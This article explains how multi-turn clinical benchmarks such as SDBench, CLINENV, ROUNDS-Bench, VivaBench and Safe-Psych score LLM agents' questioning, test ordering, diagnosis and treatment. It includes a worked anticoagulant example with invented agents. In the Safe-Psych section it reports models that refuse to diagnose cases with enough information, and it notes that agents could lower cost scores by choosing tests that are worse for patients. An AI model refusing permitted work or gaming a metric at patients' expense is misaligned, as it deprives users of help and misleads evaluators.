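# Multi-turn clinical planning benchmarks for LLM agents: how diagnostic and treatment steps are scored

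## How a multi-turn clinical test works

Multi-turn clinical planning benchmarks are standardized tests of how well a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do a doctor's work on a patient it knows little about. The model has to ask questions, order tests and make a diagnosis, and in some benchmarks it also chooses the treatment. The model and any software around it are called the agent. A case consists of one patient's information and the answers that count as correct. Researchers run an agent through a few dozen to several thousand cases and report its average score.

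Most earlier medical tests of language models were static, meaning they gave the agent all the case information at once and asked for an answer. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form as a short text containing the complaint, history, examination findings and test results, followed by a choice among listed diagnoses. Whoever wrote that text had already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to run. Those decisions are a large part of clinical work, and a static test cannot measure whether the agent would have made them.

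Static tests have also stopped separating the best models. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and concluded that the leading ones have largely mastered the older question sets, which mostly test recall. *Asclepius* (2026), a paper on clinical agents, describes how the field moved from single-question tests to agents that interview one patient or reason through one case over several steps, scored mainly on diagnosis. It reports that researchers have more recently called for simulators that run continuously, include many patients, and also grade the treatment and its timing.

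Having to ask for clinical information affects a model's score. When *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei et al., 2024) turned licensing-exam questions into simulated consultations, some models' accuracy fell to less than a tenth of what it had been on the original questions. Those models are old now, and part of the fall may come from losing the multiple-choice options rather than from having to gather the facts. *CLINENV* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it can run the same hospital case in two modes. In direct mode, the agent reads the patient's background and every recorded event up to the point of decision. In interactive mode, it starts with no clinical data and has to query a simulated patient, a nurse, a laboratory and an archive of old discharge summaries. The agent submits the same kinds of decision in both modes, so a gap between the two scores should mostly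 reflect how well it gathers information.

### The loop, step by step

A case usually opens with a short summary, which is the only information the agent starts with. In SDBench, Nori and colleagues' benchmark, the summary is two or three sentences long. One summary describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils. Antibiotics have not helped her.

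The agent then asks the patient a question (has she traveled recently?) or orders a test. The request has to be specific. SDBench, for example, expects an order for a complete blood count rather than "blood work". A turn is one exchange, in which the agent acts and receives a reply. A step is a single clinically meaningful action, such as a question, a test order, a diagnosis or a prescription. A turn may contain several steps, depending on the benchmark. *MedAction* (2026) allows one test order per turn and makes the agent restate its current best diagnosis each time, while SDBench lets the agent send several questions or several test orders in one turn. Turn counts from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

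The case simulator is the program that plays the patient and returns histories, findings and test results on request. It is often a second language model with the case file in its instructions. Some benchmarks divide this job. In *ClinicalMC* (2026), a patient program holds the complaint, history and physical findings, but not the diagnosis or treatment plan, and an examiner program supplies test results. The simulator should release exactly what a real clinician would learn from the request. If the agent orders a chest scan, it gets the scan findings without an interpretation.

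When the agent orders a test that is not in the case file, MedAction's simulator returns "UNAVAILABLE" and CLINENV's laboratory returns nothing. Nori and colleagues tried this approach in pilot studies but dropped it because the agent could infer from a missing result that it had departed from what the real doctors did. Their simulator now makes up a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. That result may be wrong, as may anything else a simulator returns.

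After each reply, the agent decides whether to continue. It can still see everything it has learned so far, and the ordered record of its steps and the replies is called the trajectory. Most benchmarks cap the trajectory's length. MedAction allows eight turns, with guidance that two to four tests are usually enough, AgentClinic's standard setting allows 20 interactions, and CLINENV allows 60 turns. SDBench also puts a price on each test, which discourages an agent from ordering everything.

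In SDBench, the agent commits to an answer once, when it names a diagnosis and the case ends. Benchmarks that cover treatment require more decisions. ClinicalMC takes the agent through triage, choice of examinations, diagnosis, assessment and a treatment plan, then repeats these steps for each later phase of the illness until the patient is ready to go home. CLINENV divides a hospital stay into stages, and at each one the agent must make the same kinds of decisions the real doctors made there, such as starting or stopping a drug, choosing a procedure or making a diagnosis. Later stages come from the real patient's record, so an agent that withholds a drug at one stage may find at the next that the patient has been taking it.

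Finally, a program, a human expert or another language model scores the agent's answers, and sometimes its whole trajectory, against a reference standard. This standard is what the benchmark's designers have decided to count as correct.

### Where the cases come from

The source of a case limits what the reference standard can be. Exam vignettes, the short patient stories in medical licensing exams, are the easiest to obtain. Exam writers give each one a single best answer, so the reference diagnosis is rarely in doubt. Schmidgall and colleagues turned vignettes into cases by having a language model split each one into parts, then checking the results by hand. The history went to the simulated patient, the examination findings to a program that returns measurements, and the diagnosis to the scoring program. But a vignette is only a paragraph long, so the simulator has to make up an answer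 when the agent asks about something the vignette leaves out. There is also usually no course of treatment to compare with the agent's plan.

Published case reports are much more detailed. SDBench uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes accounts of difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital along with the diagnosis the doctors eventually reached. That diagnosis is a strong reference standard, but the cases are a poor sample of ordinary medicine because journals pick them for what they teach. A model may also have seen the published reports in training, which is partly why Nori and colleagues kept back the 56 most recent cases as a hidden test set. *SDBench*, the benchmark's website by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, now also offers cases from hospital records and five wholly synthetic ones.

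Hospital records are the third main source and provide the most information about treatment. Most benchmarks of this kind draw on MIMIC-IV, a database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with names and other identifying details removed. According to PhysioNet, which distributes the database, MIMIC-IV covers more than 65,000 intensive-care patients and more than 200,000 emergency patients. CLINENV extracts 26,043 decisions from 3,509 hospital stays in MIMIC-IV. The reference standard these records offer is recorded care, meaning what the treating team did according to the patient's health record.

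Recorded care shows what one team did, which may not have been the only good choice or even the best one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a clinically reasonable alternative may therefore score as a miss on their benchmark. They add that this does not affect the ranking of models on the same cases, which seems too generous, since an agent that often prefers sound alternatives will lose more points than one whose choices happen to match the hospital's. One remedy is to use a second standard. A PhysioNet dataset covers MIMIC-IV patients with one of four abdominal diseases, including appendicitis and pancreatitis. Researchers can use it to compare the agent's diagnosis and treatment with the hospital's, and the steps it took to reach them with established guidelines.

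### An invented patient

The following example uses one invented patient, treated by two invented agents, to make the differences between scores easier to see.

A 61-year-old man with normal kidney function is breathless and has chest pain after a long flight. He has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has traveled to the lung and blocked an artery. The American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026) lists long travel as a risk factor and says the symptoms resemble those of other conditions, which often makes timely diagnosis difficult. The case simulator also holds an old discharge summary, which it shows only on request. The summary records that six weeks ago the man had heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a reaction that makes heparin, a common treatment for clots, dangerous for him.

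The treating team ordered an ECG, a troponin test and a CT angiogram. An ECG traces the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood from injured heart muscle. Both tests help show whether the heart is the source of the pain or is under strain. A CT angiogram scans the blood vessels and is the standard way to find or rule out a clot in the lungs. The team then gave the patient a drug called argatroban. Agents A and B worked on the same patient's case.

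| Step | Reply from the case simulator | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about symptoms | Breathlessness and chest pain after a long flight | Yes | Yes |
| Request the old records | Heparin-induced thrombocytopenia six weeks ago | No | Yes |
| Order ECG, troponin and CT angiogram | The CT angiogram shows a clot in the lung | Yes | Yes |
| Commit to a diagnosis | (none) | Pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism |
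| Start treatment | (none) | Heparin | Fondaparinux |

The drugs in this example, including heparin, are all anticoagulants, which keep blood from clotting and are the main treatment for an embolism. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) recommends low-molecular-weight heparin over the older form for patients who need to start on an injected drug. Agent A's choice would therefore seem ordinary for a patient without this man's history.

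In heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, the immune system makes antibodies against heparin bound to a protein from platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. These antibodies activate the platelets. The platelet count drops (thrombocytopenia), yet the patient forms more clots. Cuker, Arepally and colleagues (2018), in *American Society of Hematology 2018 guidelines for management of venous thromboembolism*, report that a third to a half of patients with the reaction develop clots and that roughly 5% to 10% die. They also report that, after heparin stops, the blood test for antibodies that can still activate platelets takes a median of 50 days to turn negative. Giving heparin again at six weeks is risky because more than half of such patients would probably still test positive. If a patient with these antibodies receives heparin again within about 100 days, symptoms can begin within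 minutes to 24 hours, according to the case report *Rapid-Onset Heparin-Induced Thrombocytopenia Leading to Cardiogenic Shock*.

Argatroban and fondaparinux both prevent clotting without heparin. Argatroban is given as a continuous drip, and the liver clears half of it in under an hour. Pishko, Linkins and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnosis and Management of Heparin-Induced Thrombocytopenia (HIT)*, a pocket guide to the hematology guideline, note that this short action may make it preferable for patients who are critically ill, likely to bleed or likely to need an urgent procedure. Fondaparinux is a once-daily injection that suits stable patients. The kidneys clear almost all of it, and the review *Heparin-induced thrombocytopenia* rules it out in severe kidney impairment, so this man's normal kidney function matters.

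Agent B's choice of fondaparinux is defensible. An older guideline for chest physicians, summarized in Guideline Central's *Treatment And Prevention Of Heparin-Induced Thrombocytopenia*, weakly suggests the drug for almost exactly this situation: a past reaction, a new clot with another cause, and normal kidney function. Fondaparinux is not approved for the acute form of the reaction, and the evidence comes largely from observational studies. The review *Navigating the Hemostatic Balance* cites a pooled analysis of 92 such studies, with 4,698 patients, in which outcomes were broadly similar across the non-heparin drugs, so nobody could say with confidence that the team's choice was better.

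### What a score can answer

The two agents tie if they are scored only on whether the diagnosis was right, since both named the embolism. They can also tie on treatment, because heparin and fondaparinux are equally wrong if the answer must exactly match the reference standard, which is the recorded treatment, argatroban.

A trajectory score measures whether the agent's steps were sound, and the result depends on which steps it includes. Agent A ordered every test that the treating team ordered, so it would lose no points on a score for test orders. Agent B would score higher on coverage, the share of the case's relevant facts that the agent obtained, because only agent B read the old summary. The results in CLINENV suggest that agents with similar scores on one measure often differ in coverage. GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same score for medication choices (0.097 and 0.101 out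 of 1), but GPT-5.4 had obtained 43% of the relevant facts and Llama-3.1-70B only 14%.

Agent A's habit of never opening old records would also be hard to detect from its mean score. Cuker and colleagues put the frequency of the reaction at between less than 0.1% and 7% of hospital patients who receive heparin, so the habit would leave the agent's score unchanged on nearly every embolism case and barely lower its mean.

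A benchmark can also check whether the agent did anything dangerous. This is narrower than checking whether the agent agreed with the treating team, and it needs its own reference standard, such as a list of drugs this patient must not have. Such a check would flag agent A's heparin no matter how well the agent did on the diagnosis, and it would pass both argatroban and fondaparinux.

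## Scoring the final diagnosis and the cost of reaching it

The simplest way to score a case is to mark only the agent's final diagnosis. SDBench, Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, does this and also reports the cost of the agent's questions and tests. Microsoft has used the results to argue that an AI system can diagnose difficult cases far more accurately than doctors, so it matters what the two numbers measure.

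Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive *New England Journal of Medicine* cases from 2017 to 2025, with diagnoses ranging from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn with a tumor. The agent can ask about the history or examination, order tests, or name a single diagnosis. Allowing only one diagnosis is stricter than some earlier work on the journal's cases, in which AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, read a summary of the whole case and listed ten possible diagnoses.

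### Marking the diagnosis

SDBench scores the final diagnosis with a judge model, a language model that marks another model's answers. Doctors can describe a disease in different words and still treat it the same way, so a program that compared only the text would mark many good answers wrong. The 2025 version used OpenAI's o3 as the judge. The judge has the full case file and a marking scale that physicians wrote. It compares the agent's diagnosis with the published one on the core disease, its cause, its location in the body, how specific the answer is and whether anything is missing, then gives a single score from 1 to 5.

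The table applies the scale to the invented man with the pulmonary embolism, whose clot we can suppose is in the right lung.

| Mark | Meaning | An answer that might earn it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis, or a more specific version of it | Pulmonary embolism |
| 4 | The right disease with a small gap or slip; treatment would hardly change | Pulmonary embolism in the left lung |
| 3 | The right kind of disease, but with a serious error or an unrelated diagnosis added | Pulmonary embolism and bacterial pneumonia |
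| 2 | Only a surface resemblance | Low blood oxygen, cause unknown |
| 1 | No real overlap; acting on it would probably do harm | Panic attack |

An answer counts as correct if it gets a 4 or a 5:

accuracy = (cases marked 4 or 5) ÷ (all cases)

Nori and colleagues set the cut-off at 4 because a doctor acting on an answer with that score would treat the patient much as they would with the exact diagnosis. Answers below 4 get no partial credit, so an agent that gets a 3 on every case scores 0%, the same as an agent that gets a 1 on every case, although a doctor would much prefer the first agent's answers.

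To check the judge, in-house physicians marked 112 diagnoses themselves. Half came from the most accurate AI system and half from human doctors. The researchers then measured agreement on correct versus incorrect with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two markers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks an answer correct. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the humans' diagnoses.

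The kappa of 0.70 makes agreement look weaker than it was. The judge and the physicians disagreed on only five of the 112 answers. Most of the AI system's answers were correct, and two markers who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance, which lowers kappa. For example, if the judge passed 49 of 56 answers and the physicians passed the same 49 plus three more, they would agree on 95% of the answers. Agreement expected by chance would be 82%, so kappa would be 0.70.

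In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the judge had been too strict, so its errors probably lower the reported accuracy slightly. This is reassuring because the judge and the AI system it scored both ran on o3, which might have made the judge lenient. However, the sample is small, and the physicians were from Microsoft.

### Pricing the workup

The second number is a bill:

cost = $300 × (number of visits) + (sum of the test prices)

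Questions that an agent asks in a row count as one visit, which ends when the agent orders a test. Ten questions followed by a scan therefore cost $300 plus the price of the scan. If the agent asks another question after seeing the scan, it pays for a second visit.

A language model translates each test order into the billing codes that American hospitals use, and the program looks up their prices in a 2023 list from a large US health system. This works for more than 98% of orders, and a language model estimates prices for the rest. The total excludes the cost of running the AI, which is about $0.15 per case according to the 2025 paper.

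If SDBench scored only accuracy, an agent could do well by ordering scans and biopsies freely. SDBench therefore also scores the cost of tests, and keeps the two scores separate. One agent clearly beats another only if it does better on one score and no worse on the other. The agents that no other agent beats in this way form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them requires deciding how much a correct diagnosis is worth.

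### The 2025 results

Nori and colleagues first reported results in a 2025 preprint. They recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians used a chat window to send questions and orders to the same case simulator that the AI agents used. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests.

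The AI agents in the comparison included ordinary models given a short prompt and the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system that organizes how a model works through a case. The MAI-DxO figures here come from runs with o3 as the underlying model.

| Diagnostician | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
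| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best single physician diagnosed 41% of cases correctly. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft announced that its AI system made correct diagnoses at more than four times the rate of experienced physicians.

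The physicians worked only on the 56 cases in the hidden test set, while the AI figures cover all 304. The agents tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set, even though most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the difference in cases does not seem to have favored the AI.

In the table, moving from the budgeted setting to the combined panels raises accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and cost by $4,788 per case, or roughly $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. SDBench counts every correct diagnosis equally, although that amount might be worth paying for a curable cancer and not for a condition that clears up by itself.

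### How the orchestrator works

MAI-DxO does not contain a special medical model. It prompts one ordinary model to play five doctors who discuss the case:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the favorite, points to evidence that does not fit and suggests tests that could prove it wrong.
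- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper tests that would give the same information and can veto expensive ones with little to offer.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After the discussion, the panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, which it does only if its confidence passes a threshold. In the budgeted setting, a separate model call estimates the bill so far and the price of the tests under discussion, so the panel can cancel an order before paying for it. In the most expensive setting, several panels work on the case independently and a final panel chooses among their answers. The bill covers every test any panel ordered, with duplicates counted once.

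In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The arguing is meant to prevent this kind of premature commitment, or settling on a diagnosis before obtaining evidence that could change it. MAI-DxO considered in its first round that the patient might have taken a poison in the hospital. It asked him about hand sanitizer and confirmed the answer with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

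DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a similar example from the later journal version. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and gave a vague explanation with several causes. When run within MAI-DxO, the model identified that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

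Researchers chose both stories, so the averages are better evidence. In the preprint, MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, with the largest gains for the weaker ones. For o3, the rise from 78.6% to 81.9% was not statistically significant, but the fall in cost was. A strong model already diagnosed most cases correctly, and MAI-DxO mainly reduced the number of tests it used.

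### The version in *Science*

*Science* published a new version of the study on October 22, 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the 304 journal cases. Physicians found it in 22% when they worked without references and in 36% when they had textbooks and online sources. The preprint did not include the condition with references, which is closer to practice because most doctors can look things up. It reduces MAI-DxO's advantage from about 3.8 times the physicians' accuracy to 2.3 times.

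The new version also includes more typical emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The models are also newer. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the journal cases right at about $8,400 per case. MAI-DxO lowered that cost by about $3,000 and raised accuracy by roughly four points, or about a dozen of the 304 cases. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, improved much more with MAI-DxO, from 72% to almost 87%, at a slightly lower cost. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO did not noticeably improve either model, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it.

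So the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians comes more from the underlying models than from the simulated panel of five doctors, and on the emergency cases it comes almost entirely from the models. Microsoft's researchers replied that gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible score. That could explain the emergency results if about 85% is close to the maximum on those cases, perhaps because some records do not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. Nobody seems to have established what the maximum is.

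MAI-DxO's 83% score and its reported saving over doctors probably come from different settings. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) says the researchers found that a workup costs less when the orchestrator designs it than when human doctors do. But Сизов's figures put MAI-DxO with GPT-5 at around $5,400 per journal case, while the physicians in the preprint averaged $2,963. Unless the physicians in the new study spent far more, the saving must come from a cheaper setting. EconoTimes reports such a setting, a cost-optimized version that scored 81% at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

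### Was the comparison with physicians fair?

The most common complaint is that Microsoft tested generalists on cases they would not handle alone. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, and a hospital would call in several specialists for one of the journal's cases. Neither version of the study included specialists or teams.

Nori and colleagues accept this in the preprint and call their physician figures a first approximation. They reply that no single doctor, specialist or not, could master the full range of these cases, and they ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or whole hospital teams. The reply is partly reasonable, since many patients see only a generalist. But the hospital's own doctors supplied the reference diagnoses, so a hospital team would score close to 100% on these cases by definition. The comparison shows that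 the AI system knows far more medicine than one generalist can remember, which is a narrower finding than beating doctors at diagnosis.

The conditions of the preprint study also worked against the physicians. Nori and colleagues kept them off the internet because the original cases are online and search engines now return AI-written summaries that could give hints. They also asked each physician to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. There was no time limit, but 11.8 minutes is short for a problem that took a hospital days or weeks, and some physicians may have given up on cases they would have pursued for a real patient. The group with references in the *Science* version addresses the first problem, and its score suggests that the internet ban mattered.

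The emergency cases are the best response to the objection that the test was unfairly difficult, because they are closer to what generalists see and the gap was still 33 points. But an emergency doctor's first task is often to decide who is in danger and who can go home, rather than to name the discharge diagnosis. Microsoft plans to test the system on that kind of decision in a Boston hospital.

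A separate problem would remain even if the physicians had been perfectly matched to the cases. In the preprint, every patient had a significant disease. Nobody was healthy, and nobody had a minor complaint that would pass. Nori and colleagues say that they therefore could not measure false positives, meaning diagnoses of disease in people who do not have it. The usual measure is

false-positive rate = (healthy people diagnosed with the disease) ÷ (all healthy people)

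and with no healthy people in the test, there is nothing to divide by.

A benchmark built only from patients who have a disease can hide overdiagnosis. If 50 of 1,000 breathless patients have a pulmonary embolism, an agent might correctly diagnose all 50 but also diagnose an embolism in 10% of the other 950. Of the 145 people it said had a clot in the lung, 95 would not have one, yet the agent would score 100% on a benchmark built only from the 50. The emergency cases may reduce this problem, but The Express Tribune describes their source as a database of emergency room admissions, and people admitted to hospital are usually ill.

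Cost raises a different objection, because price is only a loose guide to how invasive a test is and how long it takes. The researchers argue in the preprint that price often reflects both, so a single dollar figure can discourage several kinds of bad habits. But an MRI scan can cost more than a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from around the spinal cord with a needle, and most patients would prefer the scan. A blood culture is cheap but takes days, which may be too long for someone with a spreading infection. An agent could therefore lower its bill by choosing tests that are worse for the patient.

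Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider risk, discomfort, waiting times and test availability, and that prices vary by place and insurer. They argue that relative costs are still meaningful because every agent faces the same price list. This is enough to compare how much testing two agents did at American prices, but not to compare invasiveness or delay, which the list misprices for every agent. A benchmark could report those separately, for example as the number of invasive procedures and the hours until diagnosis.

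### Agents A and B under this rule

Agents A and B both diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, so each gets a 5 and counts as correct. Both ordered an ECG, a troponin test and a CT angiogram. If those cost $100, $50 and $1,400, each agent's bill is $1,850, including $300 for one visit. Agent B also asked for the old discharge summary, but because it asked before ordering any tests, SDBench would presumably treat that as one more question in the same visit, so the agents tie on both diagnostic score and cost.

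Agent A's heparin and agent B's fondaparinux make no difference, because the case would be over before either agent prescribed anything.

The rule could even favor agent A. Suppose agent B had waited for the scan, seen the clot, and then checked the old records for a reason to avoid heparin before choosing a drug. That would be a sensible time to check, but under SDBench's pricing it would start a second visit, and agent B would finish with the same accuracy and a bill $300 higher. Mentioning what it found might not help agent B either. If it answered "pulmonary embolism, with recent heparin-induced thrombocytopenia", the judge would have to decide whether the old reaction was a relevant detail or an unrelated diagnosis. A relevant detail would keep the score at 5, but an unrelated diagnosis could lower it to 3 and make the answer count as wrong.

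The cut-off of 4 is based on the assumption that a doctor with the right or nearly right diagnosis will give the right treatment. For this patient, the safe treatment depends on an event six weeks earlier that isn't part of the diagnosis.

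## Scoring questions, test orders and the decision to stop

A benchmark can give agent B credit for reading the old discharge summary only if it scores how an agent gathers evidence. This involves choosing what to ask for and recognizing when there is enough evidence to commit. Researchers score both skills from the trajectory.

### Counting what the agent asked for

Coverage requires a list of the case's relevant facts. Suppose the list for the man with the pulmonary embolism has eight: breathlessness, chest pain, the long flight, the ECG result, the troponin result, the clot, its location in the right lung, and the earlier reaction to heparin. Then

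coverage = (relevant facts the agent obtained) ÷ (all relevant facts in the case)

Agent A obtained seven of the eight and scores 88%. Agent B scores 100%.

An agent could reach full coverage by requesting everything, so some benchmarks also measure waste. VivaBench, modeled on the oral examinations that medical students take, reports coverage (under the name recall) together with precision. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define it as

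precision = (relevant items requested) ÷ (all items requested)

If agent B had also ordered an irrelevant genetic test, its coverage would still be 100%, but its precision would be 8/9, or 89%. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) similarly scores proficiency in questioning separately from efficiency.

A redundant request asks again for something the agent already has, or already knows to be unavailable:

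redundancy = (repeat requests that can return nothing new) ÷ (all requests)

Repeated requests need their own count because VivaBench's formulas count each item once. If agent B ordered the genetic test twice, one of its seven requests would be redundant (14%), but its precision would not change. A program that only looks for repeated test names would count some appropriate tests as redundant. For example, a second troponin test a few hours after the first is often appropriate, because a rising level suggests a heart attack.

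### How far accuracy falls when the agent has to ask

Published results give the drop in scores from static to interactive tests either in percentage points or as a relative decrease. For example, a drop from 80% to 60% is 20 percentage points, or a relative decrease of 25%.

AgentClinic's drop to below a tenth of the original accuracy is relative. In absolute terms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% of the interactive exam cases, GPT-4 51.6% and Llama 2 4.5%. Schmidgall and colleagues also found that a model's score on the original exam questions only weakly predicted its interactive score, so the static test overstated interactive performance and was a poor way to choose between models. AgentClinic is still in use as one of two multi-turn environments in Warner and colleagues' 2026 suite.

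CRAFT-MD, another early benchmark, shows how much of such a fall comes from removing the multiple-choice options. Johri, Jeong and colleagues, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, turned 2,000 vignettes into conversations with a simulated patient and tested each model with and without four answer options. With options, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.0% on the written vignettes to 62.7% in conversation. Without options, it fell from 48.6% to 26.4%. Removing the options from the written vignettes lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33.4 points, more than switching to conversation did in either format.

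The researchers also rewrote what GPT-4 had learned in each conversation as a single paragraph and asked it to diagnose from that. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9%. About 4 of the 19 lost points therefore came from having the facts scattered across a dialogue, and most of the other 15 presumably came from facts that GPT-4 never obtained. Dermatologists who read a sample of the skin disease conversations judged GPT-4's history-taking complete in 71% of them, compared with 9% for Mistral-v2-7b, a much smaller model.

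*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison with 468 cases and 15 models. Its benchmark, ROUNDS-Bench, imitates the exams in which medical students interview an actor trained to play a patient. The agent starts with the patient's basic details and main complaint, then makes one request per turn for at most ten turns. It gets no information if it asks for "everything". When a request matches something in the case file, the simulator returns the passage word for word, so the agent reads the same text as in the static version.

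Average accuracy fell by 12.75 percentage points, from about 48% to 35%, a relative fall of 27%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the static version, dates from 2025, and newer models may lose less accuracy.

| Benchmark and model | All facts given | Agent must ask | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD, GPT-4, four options | 82.0% | 62.7% | 19.3 | 24% |
| CRAFT-MD, GPT-4, no options | 48.6% | 26.4% | 22.2 | 46% |
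| ROUNDS-Bench, average of 15 models | 48% | 35% | 12.75 | 27% |
| VivaBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 35% | 34 | 49% |

VivaBench's larger gap may partly reflect its use of published case reports. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these reports may have been in the models' training data. A model is more likely to recognize a familiar report when it sees the whole text, which would raise the static score more than the interactive one.

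ROUNDS-Bench also scores whether the agent can justify its answer. With its diagnosis, the agent has to cite three findings in support. A judge model gives full marks only if all three appeared in the trajectory and clearly support the diagnosis. Then

evidence quality = (cases with full marks for evidence) ÷ (all cases)

This score fell by 24.36% in the interactive version. Zhan and colleagues do not say whether that is percentage points or a relative change, but their other results indicate points, which would mean a fall from about 61% to about 37%. A relative fall would put the static average near 49%, only 12 points above the interactive one. That gap seems too small given their report that evidence quality fell by more than accuracy did for most models.

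An agent can therefore name the right disease without having found the evidence for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct in 49.4% of interactive cases but had full marks for evidence in only 42.5%, so at least about 7% of cases had a correct but poorly supported diagnosis. Zhan and colleagues treat 7% as the actual share, but it could be higher because some cases with full marks for evidence may have had the wrong diagnosis. Their "fully supported accuracy" avoids this problem by counting only cases with full marks for both diagnosis and evidence.

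### What goes wrong

Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort VivaBench failures by type. It attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, meaning that the agent was considering the wrong diseases, 291 to stopping too early, 90 to inadequate testing, and nine to errors in disease codes. These categories overlap in practice, since an agent that never considers a disease has no reason to test for it and will probably stop early too. The counts are therefore a rough guide to the initial cause of failure.

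The agents generally had higher precision than coverage. Most of what they asked about was relevant, but they missed many other relevant items. They were weaker at ordering tests than at taking a history, and sometimes ordered obscure tests that did not help, such as genetic tests. VivaBench also requires a provisional diagnosis before any tests and a final one afterward. When agents kept a diagnosis from one stage to the next, their confidence in it tended to rise whether or not it was correct.

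### Deciding when to stop

To score premature commitment, a benchmark must specify when the evidence became sufficient. For Safe-Psych, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, took 1,048 patient notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital and divided each into as many as five sections, starting with the presenting symptoms and continuing through psychiatric history, examinations and other relevant illnesses. Two psychiatrists decided whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if so, identified the earliest section at which a doctor could have made it.

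The agent sees the first section and replies freely. A judge model then classes the reply as one of three actions:

- **Diagnose:** the agent commits to a diagnosis, and the case ends.
- **Clarify:** the agent asks for more information and receives the next section.
- **Abstain:** the agent declines to diagnose. This can be the right answer after the last section, but before then it counts as premature abstention.

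The two timing errors can be written as rates:

premature commitment = (cases diagnosed before the psychiatrists' stopping point) ÷ (all cases)

premature abstention = (cases in which the agent abstains while sections remain) ÷ (all cases)

If the psychiatrists chose the third section, an agent that diagnoses after the first has committed prematurely, and one that abstains after the second has abstained prematurely.

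When the prompt asked for a diagnosis, the vast majority of diagnoses came too early. This was partly because of the prompt. When the instructions allowed the models to wait, they made fewer premature diagnoses but missed more diagnoses. Even with the whole note and permission to abstain, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists thought contained too little information. Mistral-3.1-24B did better on those cases but refused to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that did contain enough information. An agent that never diagnoses would have a perfect score for premature commitment, so that score means little unless the benchmark also reports missed diagnoses.

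Only about 9% of the notes were insufficient, which makes the 60% figure less stable than the size of the dataset suggests. The reference point may also be too early, because the psychiatrists read the whole note before choosing a section, and early hints can look decisive to someone who knows what comes later. When the psychiatrists disagreed, Presacan and colleagues used the earlier section. Both choices favor the models, so the true rate of premature commitment may be higher than reported.

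Safe-Psych tests only the decision to stop. Any request for clarification brings the next section, so a vague question works as well as a good one. Agent A would also do well under this kind of rule, even though it chose a drug too early. It named the embolism after seeing the scan, and the old discharge summary would not have changed that diagnosis.

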